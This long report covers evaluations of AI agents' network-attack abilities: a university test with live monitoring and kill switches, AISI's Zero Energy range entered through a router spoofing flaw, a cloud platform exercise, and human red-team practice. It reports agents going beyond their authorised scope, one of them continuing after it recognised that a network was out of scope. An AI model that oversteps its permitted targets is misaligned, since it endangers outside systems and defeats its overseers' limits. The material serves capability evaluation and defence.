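Students and staff were using the network during the test, so a careless scan or exploit could have interrupted their work or destroyed data. Lin and colleagues limited the test in advance to a list of address ranges, which excluded other university systems and outside companies' servers. The agents' instructions told them to keep all test data on the assigned machine and to identify disruptive attacks without carrying them out. ARTEMIS checked each finding against the permitted ranges before submitting it, but by then it had already contacted the target machine.

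A member of the research team watched every agent run live. These monitors were computer science students with experience in networking and security, and the university's IT department had trained them. At the same time, someone from IT watched the network's logs for problems. The monitors could stop a run in three independent ways:

- end the agent's process
- shut down the machine it was running on
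- cut that machine's network connection

Having three ways matters because any one might fail. For instance, a sub-agent could keep running after the main process ends, but it can't send anything once the machine is off or disconnected.

The researchers saw no out-of-scope or unsafe activity from any participant, which is reassuring about these runs, but there were few of them. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the agent working alone made 73 attempts on targets outside its written scope. Of the 20 testers who used AI, 15 went out of scope at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't use it. In one case, the agent suggested attacking a network outside the scope, the tester selected that option, and the agent treated the choice as permission. It continued even after recognising that the original scope didn't include the network.

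Yu and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing the scope in software, by checking each action against a list of permitted targets or filtering the agent's traffic. This would also make live monitoring easier, since one person can hardly check every command from eight sub-agents before it runs. But a filter can't distinguish a harmless request to a permitted server from one that deletes its data, and cutting the connection afterwards won't restore the data.

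## Zero Energy: a UK test range where a setup error opened the inner network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests advanced AI models before and after their release. To measure how well they can attack a whole network, it uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, in every run they completed. AISI had intended the agents to break in from the edge of the network, but a setup error let them contact the protected machines directly.

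### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI also tests models with capture-the-flag challenges, short puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI started building its own ranges because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. On a range, an agent must carry out a long series of steps across many machines.

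One of these ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the attacks in its ranges "begin at the point of initial network access". An agent on The Last Ones therefore doesn't have to find a way in from the internet.

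In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still making progress near the limit.

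AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had network access. It did not claim that the model could get that access. It also could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the range had no active defenders and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms.

Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the attempt showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. When each step of a test depends on the one before it, an agent that fails an early step never gets to try the later ones.

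A newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is only weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions with nine successes between them would differ by at least three about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had finished that range before.

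### A hardened network with no planted route

The designers of The Last Ones planted weaknesses that together form a route to the goal. Failures are easy to interpret because a solution exists and the agent didn't complete it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. Before the first success, nobody could be sure that the goal could be reached.

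Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and NCSC reviewed the design.

The network has three separate Active Directory forests, one each for the company's general business, management systems and research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several other protections. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, which helps keep their powerful credentials off the machines an intruder is most likely to capture. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, which makes it harder to intercept or alter. It also runs endpoint protection, software that looks for and blocks suspicious activity on individual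 machines.

The agents ran commands on a Kali Linux virtual machine with a network connection but no account in any of the company's domains. Their task was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering the password hash of that domain's built-in Administrator account. They received only this objective, whereas Cochise had a list of likely usernames on GOAD and NeuroSploit had an ordinary user's password.

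| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines used that time, but the median run took nearly three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also objects to coverage that compared the five hours the model took to pass the test with the five months AISI spent building it. That comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would take.

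Both Astra models went well beyond running known attacks. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Zorz, the agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography, network protocols and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

The Astra results also make GPT-5.6 Sol's failure easier to interpret, because the other two models showed that a route existed. Sol's failure alone would have left that uncertain. AISI acknowledges that Sol might still have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

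Shorter tests gave little indication of such a large gap. On a set of small network-attack tasks, Irregular measured an average success rate of 94% for Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Tasks that both models nearly always solve can't show which of them could sustain an original attack for 40 hours. Access probably doesn't explain the gap on Zero Energy, because AISI describes the same starting position for all three models.

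### How the error changed the starting position

The range was designed so that an agent would first have to break into one of the outward-facing machines, which outsiders can contact, before it could reach the protected internal services and the domain controllers. The attackers at the East Asian university took a similar route when they tunneled into its internal network through a captured server.

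AISI had misconfigured the range's router, which passes traffic between the parts of the network. According to the technical report, as Zorz quotes it, the agent could "spoof connections originating from within the range", meaning it could make its traffic appear to come from a machine inside, and the router would let the traffic through. The agents could then reach the internal services and domain controllers from their starting machine without first breaking into an outward-facing one, so the range did not test entry as intended.

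According to Thesis9, AISI says the error in effect put the agents in the place of an intruder who had already broken in. This fairly describes what they could reach, but a real foothold usually gives an attacker more. A captured server has files to search, and it often holds saved passwords or an account that other machines accept. A captured staff account comes with that employee's permissions. The agents on Zero Energy could reach the network as an insider could, which was more access than AISI intended, but they lacked the insider's account or credentials that testers usually get in an assumed breach test.

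The error arguably made the test more realistic. Companies misconfigure routers too, and nobody planted this flaw for the agents to find. The agents were given only an objective, so they had to discover for themselves that the router would accept falsified traffic. Experts had reviewed the network's design, but a design review doesn't establish that the equipment behaves as designed. A network's owner can easily check this by trying to connect from each zone to the zones that should be closed to it.

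Still, one faulty router can't show how many companies have a similar opening. In a company without such an opening, the agent would have to break into an outward-facing machine or get in some other way, such as with a stolen password. These runs don't measure how often an agent would succeed at either.

### What 12 out of 12 supports

An agent that succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs may still have a true success rate below 100%. If it succeeds with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, it gets a perfect score with probability $p^{12}$. An agent with a 50% success rate would get a perfect score only once in 4,096 sets of twelve runs on average, so that rate is very hard to reconcile with the result. A 90% success rate is plausible, since it would produce a perfect score 28% of the time.

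An exact 95% confidence interval draws the line where a perfect score would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$p^{12} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/12} \approx 0.735$$

The interval therefore runs from about 74% to 100%. (The other 2.5% normally covers rates that are too high, but no rate can exceed 100%.) For GPT-6 Astra, 11 successes in 11 runs give a lower limit of about 72%. Counting its interrupted run as a failure would reduce this to about 62%, but there is little reason to do so because the fault was unrelated to the agent.

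These limits account only for chance variation between runs on this one network from the same starting position, not for differences between networks. Twelve runs on a single network are much weaker evidence about companies in general than one run on each of twelve networks would be. If every successful run depended on the router error, for example, correcting that one setting might have turned all twelve successes into failures.

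The result also doesn't measure entry from outside. In the foothold formula, it estimates the chance of reaching the goal from a foothold, but the chance of gaining that foothold is unknown. If an agent could break into an outward-facing machine in 30% of runs and then had the success rate measured on Zero Energy, it would complete the whole attack in 22% to 30% of runs. With a 5% chance of entry, it would complete the attack in about 4% to 5% of runs. The unknown chance of entry therefore affects the estimate far more than the uncertainty in the measured success rate.

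This affects how strongly the test supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the two models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out new "end-to-end" attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI considers its results good support for the rating, especially for the second criterion. The agents clearly worked from a high-level goal and devised new methods, but a complete attack on a company normally includes getting in, so the evidence for "end-to-end" is weaker. OpenAI also based the rating on its own tests, so the rating doesn't depend on Zero Energy.

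### Succeeding without a password

Although the entry stage was missing, the agents still started without a valid login and finished with the secret of the most powerful account in the research domain. A lack of credentials did not stop either Astra model in any completed run.

This is much stronger evidence than Cochise's captures on GOAD, which has many deliberately planted ways to get a first account. SpecterOps and AISI planted none in Zero Energy and had tried to close the usual routes from network access to a first account, but the agents still found a way.

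The agents overcame their lack of credentials through skill, but AISI's mistake removed much of the limit on what they could reach. The test therefore does not show that a network boundary no longer stops a strong agent, because the agents did not face the boundary AISI designed. But a company should not assume that an intruder who can reach its domain controllers will be stuck for long without a password.

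NCSC's advice after the test focuses on what attackers can reach. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urges organisations to take systems off the internet that don't need to be there. It suggests moving many of the rest behind a VPN or an identity check, and patching within hours whatever remains exposed. Zero Energy can't show how well these measures work, because the agents skipped the stage where the measures would matter. But if an agent almost always succeeds once inside, halving its chance of getting in halves the overall risk, while a modest improvement to internal defences may change very little.

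Internal defences can still be worth the money. Zero Energy's protections may have helped to defeat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Many attackers don't use the best available models. Strong protections can also slow an agent down, giving defenders more time to notice it.

### No defenders, and some protections switched off

Zero Energy had no security team. Its automated endpoint protection could block some actions, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, disabled accounts or disconnected machines. The runs therefore don't show whether the agents could have stayed hidden or kept their access after someone noticed them.

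Judging by the running times, a team that detected the agent and cut it off within five hours would have stopped all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, while a team that took 16 hours would have been too late in at least half of them. With GPT-6 Astra, a 16-hour response would have stopped at least half of the completed runs, so the newer model leaves defenders considerably less time. These estimates assume that the agent would have worked at the same speed under observation. An agent that tried to avoid attention might work more slowly, and one that lost an account might look for another.

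KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC thinks attacks of this kind would probably be detectable. GPT-6 Astra's middling evasion score in Irregular's tests somewhat supports this view. But detection helps only if someone responds in time, and many organisations have nobody watching at night.

AISI also had to switch off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, because they didn't work well on the range's nested virtual machines, which run inside other virtual machines. Credential Guard isolates some login secrets so that an intruder who takes over a computer can't simply read them from memory. Without it, an agent that captured one machine could find it easier to get into further accounts. How much easier depends on how often the agents needed such secrets.

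AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November on systems whose security updates dated from before September 2026. A company that had installed every later update might have closed some of the flaws the agents could use. Many companies take longer than two months to patch internal systems, so this caveat matters most for well-run networks.

Zero Energy was not fully hardened, because Credential Guard was off and some updates were missing. These gaps may explain why GPT-6 Astra succeeded eleven times there but never against the fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. An attacker facing a whole network can also look for the weakest connection between its parts, which may not be possible when the target is a single well-protected program.

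### A small network with nobody working on it

Most companies now use cloud services to manage logins, but Zero Energy had no cloud systems, which AISI acknowledges is unusual. It was also smaller and tidier than most corporate networks, which tend to accumulate old servers, forgotten accounts and permissions that nobody remembers granting. An agent would have more to search through in a larger, messier network, but also more chances to find something useful.

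The range had no real users either, so the agents couldn't trick an employee into revealing a password or exploit one that someone had reused. A real company might be easier than Zero Energy for an attacker who is good at deception, but its employees might also report that something looks wrong.

Zero Energy's goal was also narrow. An attacker succeeds by recovering the Administrator's password hash, which gives control of the research domain. A real thief would still have to find the valuable research and get it out unnoticed, although someone who wanted only a few documents might not need control of the domain at all.

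AISI kept internet access off throughout. An attacker's agent could normally look up documentation, download tools and search for recently published flaws. The agents on Zero Energy had to rely on what the model had learned in training and what was on their machine, which may be one reason they built so many tools. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

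Internet access in tests like these carries risks for people outside them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which agents had open internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted outside the scope of the test. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding finer network controls to its ranges, along with live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions.

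### Who can use a model this capable

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the cyber safeguards that normally make a model refuse or limit its help with hacking. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told the *Guardian* that it released the model with tighter safeguards, and it reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. A member of the public who gave the released model the same task should therefore expect much less help. The test measures what the model can do without safeguards, and the risk to companies also depends on how well the released model's restrictions hold.

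Restrictions of this kind offer much less protection with open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. The attackers in the Cairn intrusions that Unit 42 traced used two open-weight model families, GLM and DeepSeek. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on its hacking tests. A full 100-million-token run on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

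NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a level comparable to the Astra models' during 2027. That is plausible but not a simple extrapolation, because AISI warned that the past gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps of 2026. The open-weight models were also further behind on the ranges than on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model that never finished that range in AISI's tests.

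NCSC says Zero Energy doesn't yet prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thinks the latest models could "possibly", or even probably, compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. Both statements fit the evidence, because agents repeatedly compromised one hardened network, but they could already reach its inner systems, and many real networks have weaker defences.

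### Testing entry separately

AISI plans to give the next version of Zero Energy two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. If everything else stays the same, the difference between the two success rates will measure how much the entry stage protects the network.

If GPT-6.2 Astra again succeeded in all 12 runs from the foothold but in only 6 of 12 from outside, this would suggest that having to gain entry stops about half of its attacks. With so few runs, the exact 95% interval for the outside success rate would be 21% to 79%. About 100 runs from outside would narrow it to roughly ten percentage points either side of 50%. At the median price of $168 a run, they would cost about $17,000, although failed runs may cost more because an agent can use up its whole budget before it stops.

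AISI will also need to decide which files, accounts and permissions come with the foothold. To compare the new results with those from November, it would need at least some runs that reproduce the accidental starting position, with access to the inner network but no credentials.

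## Starting as an ordinary staff member: the AI Security Institute's own cloud platform

The agents on Zero Energy could reach the inner network but had no account there. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which AISI published in July 2026, describes a security test that assumed an attacker with both network access and an account. Over two weeks, AISI staff used a range of frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of AISI's own research platform. The assumed attacker started as an ordinary researcher and tried to get at other researchers' data.

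### The boundary between colleagues

AISI says the platform gives each researcher a machine, data, computing power and a way to deploy finished applications. It runs on AWS, where the separation between users depends largely on settings. In an example from AWS, two research projects share one platform, but each has its own file storage, network rules and roles (sets of permissions that a person or program can take on).

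To read a stored file, a program sends AWS a request with proof of its role, and AWS checks whether that role may read the file. If a wrong setting lets one researcher take on a colleague's role, AWS will give that researcher the colleague's files. Engineers call this a misconfiguration. The cloud software is working as designed, so a security update won't fix it.

The assumed attacker had shell access on a developer's virtual machine. The goals were to gain permissions that a researcher shouldn't have, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) starts its agents from a similar position and lists several ways to gain such access, including phishing, a password reused from an earlier breach and a malicious insider. Muncaster (2026), in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*,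 reports a real case where an attacker got an AWS access key through a weak internet-facing application and used AI only once inside.

AISI ran the exercise on a staging copy of the platform, where engineers test changes before applying them to the real one. The copy was completely separate and held no real data, so a successful attack could not expose anyone's research.

### Three ways of using the models

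For the source-code review, staff asked a commercial coding agent to act as a security reviewer for the platform's private code repository. AISI's engineers define the platform's infrastructure in Python code, so a reviewer can look for mistakes in the infrastructure as well as the software. The agent read this code without attacking the running system.

Staff built the test with Inspect, the AI Security Institute's open-source framework for evaluating models. The autonomous agent attacked the staging system, starting with an ordinary researcher's access and trying to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.

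In the remaining approach, a security researcher steered a commercial coding agent and approved each action before it ran. The researcher manually investigated the most promising leads while the agent continued listing what was visible to it.

| | Source code alone | Autonomous agent | Researcher steering a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model worked on | Private code repository | Running staging system | Running staging system |
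| Human time to get started | Least | More | Most |
| Human time in the end | Most | Less | Less |
| Main result | Most reports rated high or critical, many of them overstated | Five-step route to other users' data | The same route |

AISI did not publish the hours that each approach took, but a simple formula shows how the easiest one to start could end up taking the most time. If setting up takes $S$ hours and produces $n$ reports, each of which takes an engineer $t$ hours to check, the total is

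$$T = S + n\,t$$

Suppose a code review takes one hour to set up and produces 200 reports that each take half an hour to check, for a total of 101 hours. An autonomous agent that takes 30 hours to build and produces ten findings, each needing an hour to check, takes 40 hours in total. The model's speed makes the code review more time-consuming, because the model can add reports much faster than anyone can check them.

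### Why the code review was so noisy

An experienced engineer who knew the code found that many of the problems the model reported were less serious than described, or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate compromises by AISI. Others had a safeguard elsewhere in the code that the model had not checked for. Staff sometimes had a second model filter the reports first, but picking out the important ones still took the judgement of the most experienced engineers.

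*Sifting the Noise* (2026) gives an example of how such false alarms arise. A model flagged a database query as open to tampering by an attacker, because one branch of the program put a visitor's input into it. The program used that branch only if a certain sum was 200 or less, and the sum was always 232. An agent calculated the sum and rightly dismissed the warning. A cloud platform offers many more chances for this kind of mistake, since a permission that looks dangerous in one file may be made harmless by a rule in another.

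Weaker models can produce far more false positives. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 49% to 90% for general-purpose open-source models, including the now dated Qwen2.5. Those rates are weak evidence of how often the frontier models in AISI's exercise were wrong.

A related government exercise had the same problem with source code alone. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine organisations used frontier models to scan public government code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, excluding staff time. The organisations already knew about some of these problems and had mitigated them. One team passed each project through six AI stages that challenged each other's conclusions, and a person still checked the results.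 According to dig.watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the NCSC has warned organisations to consider what staff and other resources they will need before they start looking for flaws with AI.

Code review can still find very serious flaws. In one government project, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that an outsider could run code on a machine used for automated software tasks by posting a specially written comment on a proposed change. The outsider might then have taken secrets and altered the project. The models found this flaw by reading public code, without a login to the department's systems.

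Reading code can also miss problems. *Ulysses* (2026), which presents a tool for testing web applications, points out that a running system may behave differently from its code. For example, if an engineer widens a permission by hand and forgets to update the repository, the code will still look safe. The tool therefore reads the source to plan an attack, then confirms that the attack works by checking its effect on the running application.

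A failed attack doesn't prove that a flaw can't be exploited. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) uses a separate verdict, "not triggered", for suspected flaws that its agent tried and failed to exploit, since they might still be exploitable under other conditions. An owner who dismisses every reported code flaw that an agent can't reproduce will probably dismiss some real ones.

### Five steps to other people's data

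Both approaches that used the running system found a mistake in how AISI had isolated parts of its environment. The mistake let an ordinary user gain extra permissions, impersonate other users, and reach their data and running programs. Those users did not have to click on anything or make a mistake for this to work. AISI has fixed the problem and described it only in general terms.

The attack required five steps in sequence. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

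An agent on the running system has an advantage with long chains because it can try each step before planning the next. A failed command exposes a wrong guess immediately, and a successful one gives the agent new access to work with. Code reviewers can look for chains too, and one of the government teams had a dedicated set of agents do this, but reviewers have to work out the effect of each step without seeing it. If a model reading the code judged each step correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it would get every step of a five-step chain right only $0.8^5$ of the time, or about 33%.

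One model found the whole chain for under £150 in tokens, and the entire project used less than £1,000. Neither figure includes staff time, which almost certainly cost far more over two weeks. For an attacker who already has a researcher's account, £150 is closer to the real cost, because they need only one working route and don't have to sort through hundreds of reports or repair anything.

AISI did not name the models, but it reports that all found something worth fixing and that the most capable could combine several flaws. The exercise predates both Astra models, so current agents may well do better from the same starting position.

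### Why an outside test could not have examined this boundary

The rules that keep researchers out of each other's data apply once somebody is using the platform as a researcher. A tester without an account can examine the login page and other internet-facing parts of the platform, but can't request a colleague's files as a researcher could. If the tester never gets in, those rules go untested, and a tester who does get in has only the remaining time to test them from the inside.

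An outside tester with the source code could suspect that one user can impersonate another, but would still need a user's access to prove it on the running system. The same problem arose with the invoicing application.

The boundary matters most when many people share a platform. Imagine 100 researchers, each with a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of their account to an attacker, independently of the others. If the boundary holds, each researcher's data is exposed only when their own account falls, which has a 0.5% chance. If any captured account opens everyone's data, the yearly chance that an attacker can reach a given researcher's data is

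$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

That is nearly 80 times as high, although the accounts are no easier to steal. A malicious employee doesn't have to steal an account, so the platform's outer defences make no difference against that kind of attacker.

### What the monitoring caught and missed

The staging copy had the same detection systems and defences as the production platform. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and runs a small sensor on individual machines, flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour as abnormal. It detected repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

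An intruder with a valid account is hard to spot because many of their actions, such as running commands, opening files and using roles, are also part of researchers' ordinary work. Repeated failed attempts stand out, but an attacker who already knew the five steps could avoid most of them. AISI does not report whether either system flagged the successful chain, so the alerts are only weak evidence that its staff would have noticed a careful attacker in time.

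The unexpected traffic may also have been easier to notice on a staging system, where few people work, than on a busy platform. Later that July, during the separate hacking tests in which agents acted outside their scope, AISI's general monitoring detected suspicious data transfers only after they had happened. AISI has since introduced real-time monitoring for its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

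### How much the exercise can show

The target is the exercise's main strength. Unlike GOAD or Zero Energy, the platform was a copy of a real system that people depended on. Nobody had planted its flaws or built it to test AI agents. AISI says the findings applied equally to the production platform. But a copy without real users lacks the passwords that people leave in files and the permissions they grant each other for convenience, so an attacker on the production platform might have found an easier route than the five-step one.

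AISI tested its own platform. The engineers who built the autonomous test knew the platform, so their instructions may have pointed the agent in useful directions. An outsider with a stolen account would have to learn the layout first, though a dishonest employee might already know it well. AISI also had the best people to judge whether a finding was real, but no independent team has published a check of the results, and AISI chose which details to release.

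The comparison between the three approaches is informal. AISI does not report giving them equal budgets, or say whether the agents on the running system could also read the source code. If they could, combining the two kinds of access may explain some of their success. The difference in noise is probably real, since the government exercise had similar trouble with code alone. However, these results don't show how many hours a researcher's account saved.

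The two-week exercise found a hole in the boundary but could not rule out others. AISI expects that larger token budgets could uncover more problems, and it plans to repeat the exercise as models change.

AISI also made no comparable attempt from the internet, so the exercise doesn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to get an ordinary researcher's account. The five-step flaw needed fixing either way, but knowing how hard that is would help AISI decide whether to spend its next two weeks on the login system or on the permissions behind it.

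## When testers are given help to get in: European bank tests and US government red teams

Human testers also run out of routes, accounts and time. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has a red team that attacks other organisations' networks, and two of its earlier reports describe exercises in which the team got stuck. In early 2023, the team took full control of one enclave (a separate part of a network) at a federal agency but lacked the credentials to move beyond it (CISA, 2024). In another exercise, described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, phishing failed, and the team eventually got in through a web shell (a small program for running commands on a web server) that earlier security testers had left behind. Without the web shell, CISA might have had little to report about the inside of the network.

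Organisers can give stuck testers a leg-up, such as an account or a foothold, so that the test can go on without depending on luck. The European rules for testing banks set out who may give this help and what the testers must record about it.

### How a leg-up works in a European bank test

The European Central Bank's (ECB) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes how to test banks with realistic attacks on their live systems, based on research into who might attack the bank and how. TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming. An EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires many financial firms to undergo such tests. The most significant banks must hold one at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190*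 (2025) sets the detailed rules, which mirror TIBER-EU, and calls these exercises threat-led penetration tests.

A small control team, mostly bank staff, manages the test and keeps it secret from the colleagues who defend the network. Test managers from a public authority oversee it. The testers try to reach agreed objectives, called flags, in the systems behind the bank's most important functions. They have at least 12 weeks for the attack, far longer than an ordinary penetration test lasts.

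The regulation defines a leg-up as help or information that the control team gives to testers who cannot advance on their own and have no other reasonable alternative. Lack of time counts as a reason, so testers don't have to prove that a route is impossible.

A leg-up can give testers information or access. Information such as the name of the server that handles payments saves them a search. If they are given access, such as a staff account or a connection to the internal network, this removes a limit that they might never get past by searching.

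Although a leg-up is a last resort, the testers have to plan for it before the attack begins. For each route they expect to take, their plan lists the leg-ups they might need and the deadlines for providing them. The control team and the authority both approve the plan. During the attack, the control team has to provide the planned help on time, and both the control team and the test managers must approve any new or changed leg-up. Setting the deadlines in advance makes it harder for a bank to hide weak internal systems by keeping the testers outside until time runs out.

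The testers' report is due within four weeks of the end of the attack. It must list any leg-ups, the flags the testers reached and missed, and the routes that worked and failed. The bank's summary for the authority must also list the leg-ups. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), testers also record any other allowance the control team made and any action by the defenders that affected the test.

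The authority then issues an attestation, a formal record that the bank has carried out the test. It must include the dates, the functions in scope and whether the bank used its own staff as testers, but it doesn't have to mention leg-ups. Someone who sees only the attestation may therefore be unable to tell whether the testers got in without help.

Under the rules, if the defenders notice the test, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, and the test managers decide whether to accept it. If the test can't continue any other way, the testers and defenders can work together openly for a limited period. After the attack, they replay it together and can explore parts the testers never managed to complete.

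### One test, two findings

Suppose a bank's test lasts 12 weeks, and the plan says the control team will give the testers a standard staff account and company laptop if they haven't got in after five weeks. The bank's filters block their phishing emails, and they find no flaw they can exploit in its public servers, so they receive the account and laptop at the end of week five. They reach the payment system at the end of week eight.

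The report should contain two separate findings:

1. Starting from the internet, the testers did not get into the bank in five weeks with the methods in the plan.
2. Starting from a staff account and laptop that the bank supplied, they reached the payment system in three weeks.

If a summary for the board leaves out the testers' failure to break in, the directors may think outsiders can reach the payment system unaided. The summary also has to include the route the testers took from a staff laptop to the payments, or nobody will repair it.

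Neither finding gives a usable percentage for the foothold formula, because each comes from a single attempt. One failure in one attempt gives an exact 95% interval of 0% to 97.5% for the chance of entry, and one success in one attempt gives an interval of 2.5% to 100% for the chance of completing the rest of the attack. The bank learns much more from the details, such as which filter stopped the emails and which permissions the testers used to reach the payments.

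The testers also have to keep track of what they learned from the leg-up. Suppose that in week nine they read an internal document about a forgotten login page for suppliers, then use that page to get in from the internet. The bank should close the page, but the testers found it with inside knowledge, so it doesn't change the result of the first five weeks.

### What happened when CISA attacked two organisations

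In August 2026 CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs*, which describes two red-team exercises it ran at the same time with similar methods. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that watches for attacks and responds to them.) CISA did not name the targets, but Organisation A was in the government services sector and Organisation B was a water utility. The details below come from The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) and Starks's *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (2026), which quotes CISA's report at length.

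| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| How the team got in | Default passwords on a web application, then phishing from an internal email address | Phishing emails |
| Footholds it gained | Four workstations | Three workstations, which defenders isolated after 2, 10 and 20 minutes |
| Access supplied | None reported | One internal machine, without administrator rights |
| How far it went | Control of the domain, three sensitive business systems, cloud resources | Control of the domain, sensitive business systems, cloud resources, a gateway next to the industrial control network |
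| Defenders' response | Did not act on the alerts | Cut off the original footholds and later isolated the gateway |

At Organisation A, the team used a misconfigured certificate service to gain more permissions in the domain. It found passwords stored in plain text and cloud access keys that never expired. It then read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed the attack.

The emails showed that the software had raised low- and medium-severity alerts, but these were buried among thousands of false alarms from ordinary business activity, some rated more severe. Analysts investigated one real alert and dismissed it because they could not find out who owned the server. They also had limited authority to act. Another detection tool would have done little to help this organisation, which already had several that didn't share information.

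At Organisation B, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the defenders disconnected each workstation within 20 minutes. But the testers had already copied a map of the domain's users, groups and computers from one workstation, according to Trout Software, a security vendor.

CISA then switched to an assumed breach test. A few employees who knew about the exercise ran the team's program on an internal machine, under a standard user account. This gave the team roughly the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the phishing. The team found a service account's password in a readable configuration file. That account had enough privileges on a domain controller for the team to copy the controller's secrets, and the team then took control of the domain.

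The team then reached a gateway next to the utility's industrial control network. The gateway blocked outgoing internet connections, so the team could not control it remotely. The defenders detected the activity and isolated it. The team did not enter the industrial systems.

Short accounts of the exercise can easily leave out the machine supplied to the team. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary for water companies, reports that the team eventually gained full control in each case and that the cases differed in how quickly the team was detected. It does not mention that the utility's own staff let the team back in, so a reader could conclude that the quick response only delayed the attackers, when it had removed all three of their footholds.

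### Is supplied access a fair test?

Supporters of assumed breach point out that real attackers have more time and more attempts than testers do. If an attacker has a 4% chance of getting in each week, and the weeks are independent, the chances over five weeks and over a year are

$$1 - 0.96^{5} \approx 0.18 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.96^{52} \approx 0.88$$

A team with five weeks would usually fail to get into a bank that a patient attacker would usually breach eventually. The weeks are not fully independent, because defenders learn from failed attempts and an attacker may run out of ideas. But a bank also faces more than one attacker, any of whom may succeed.

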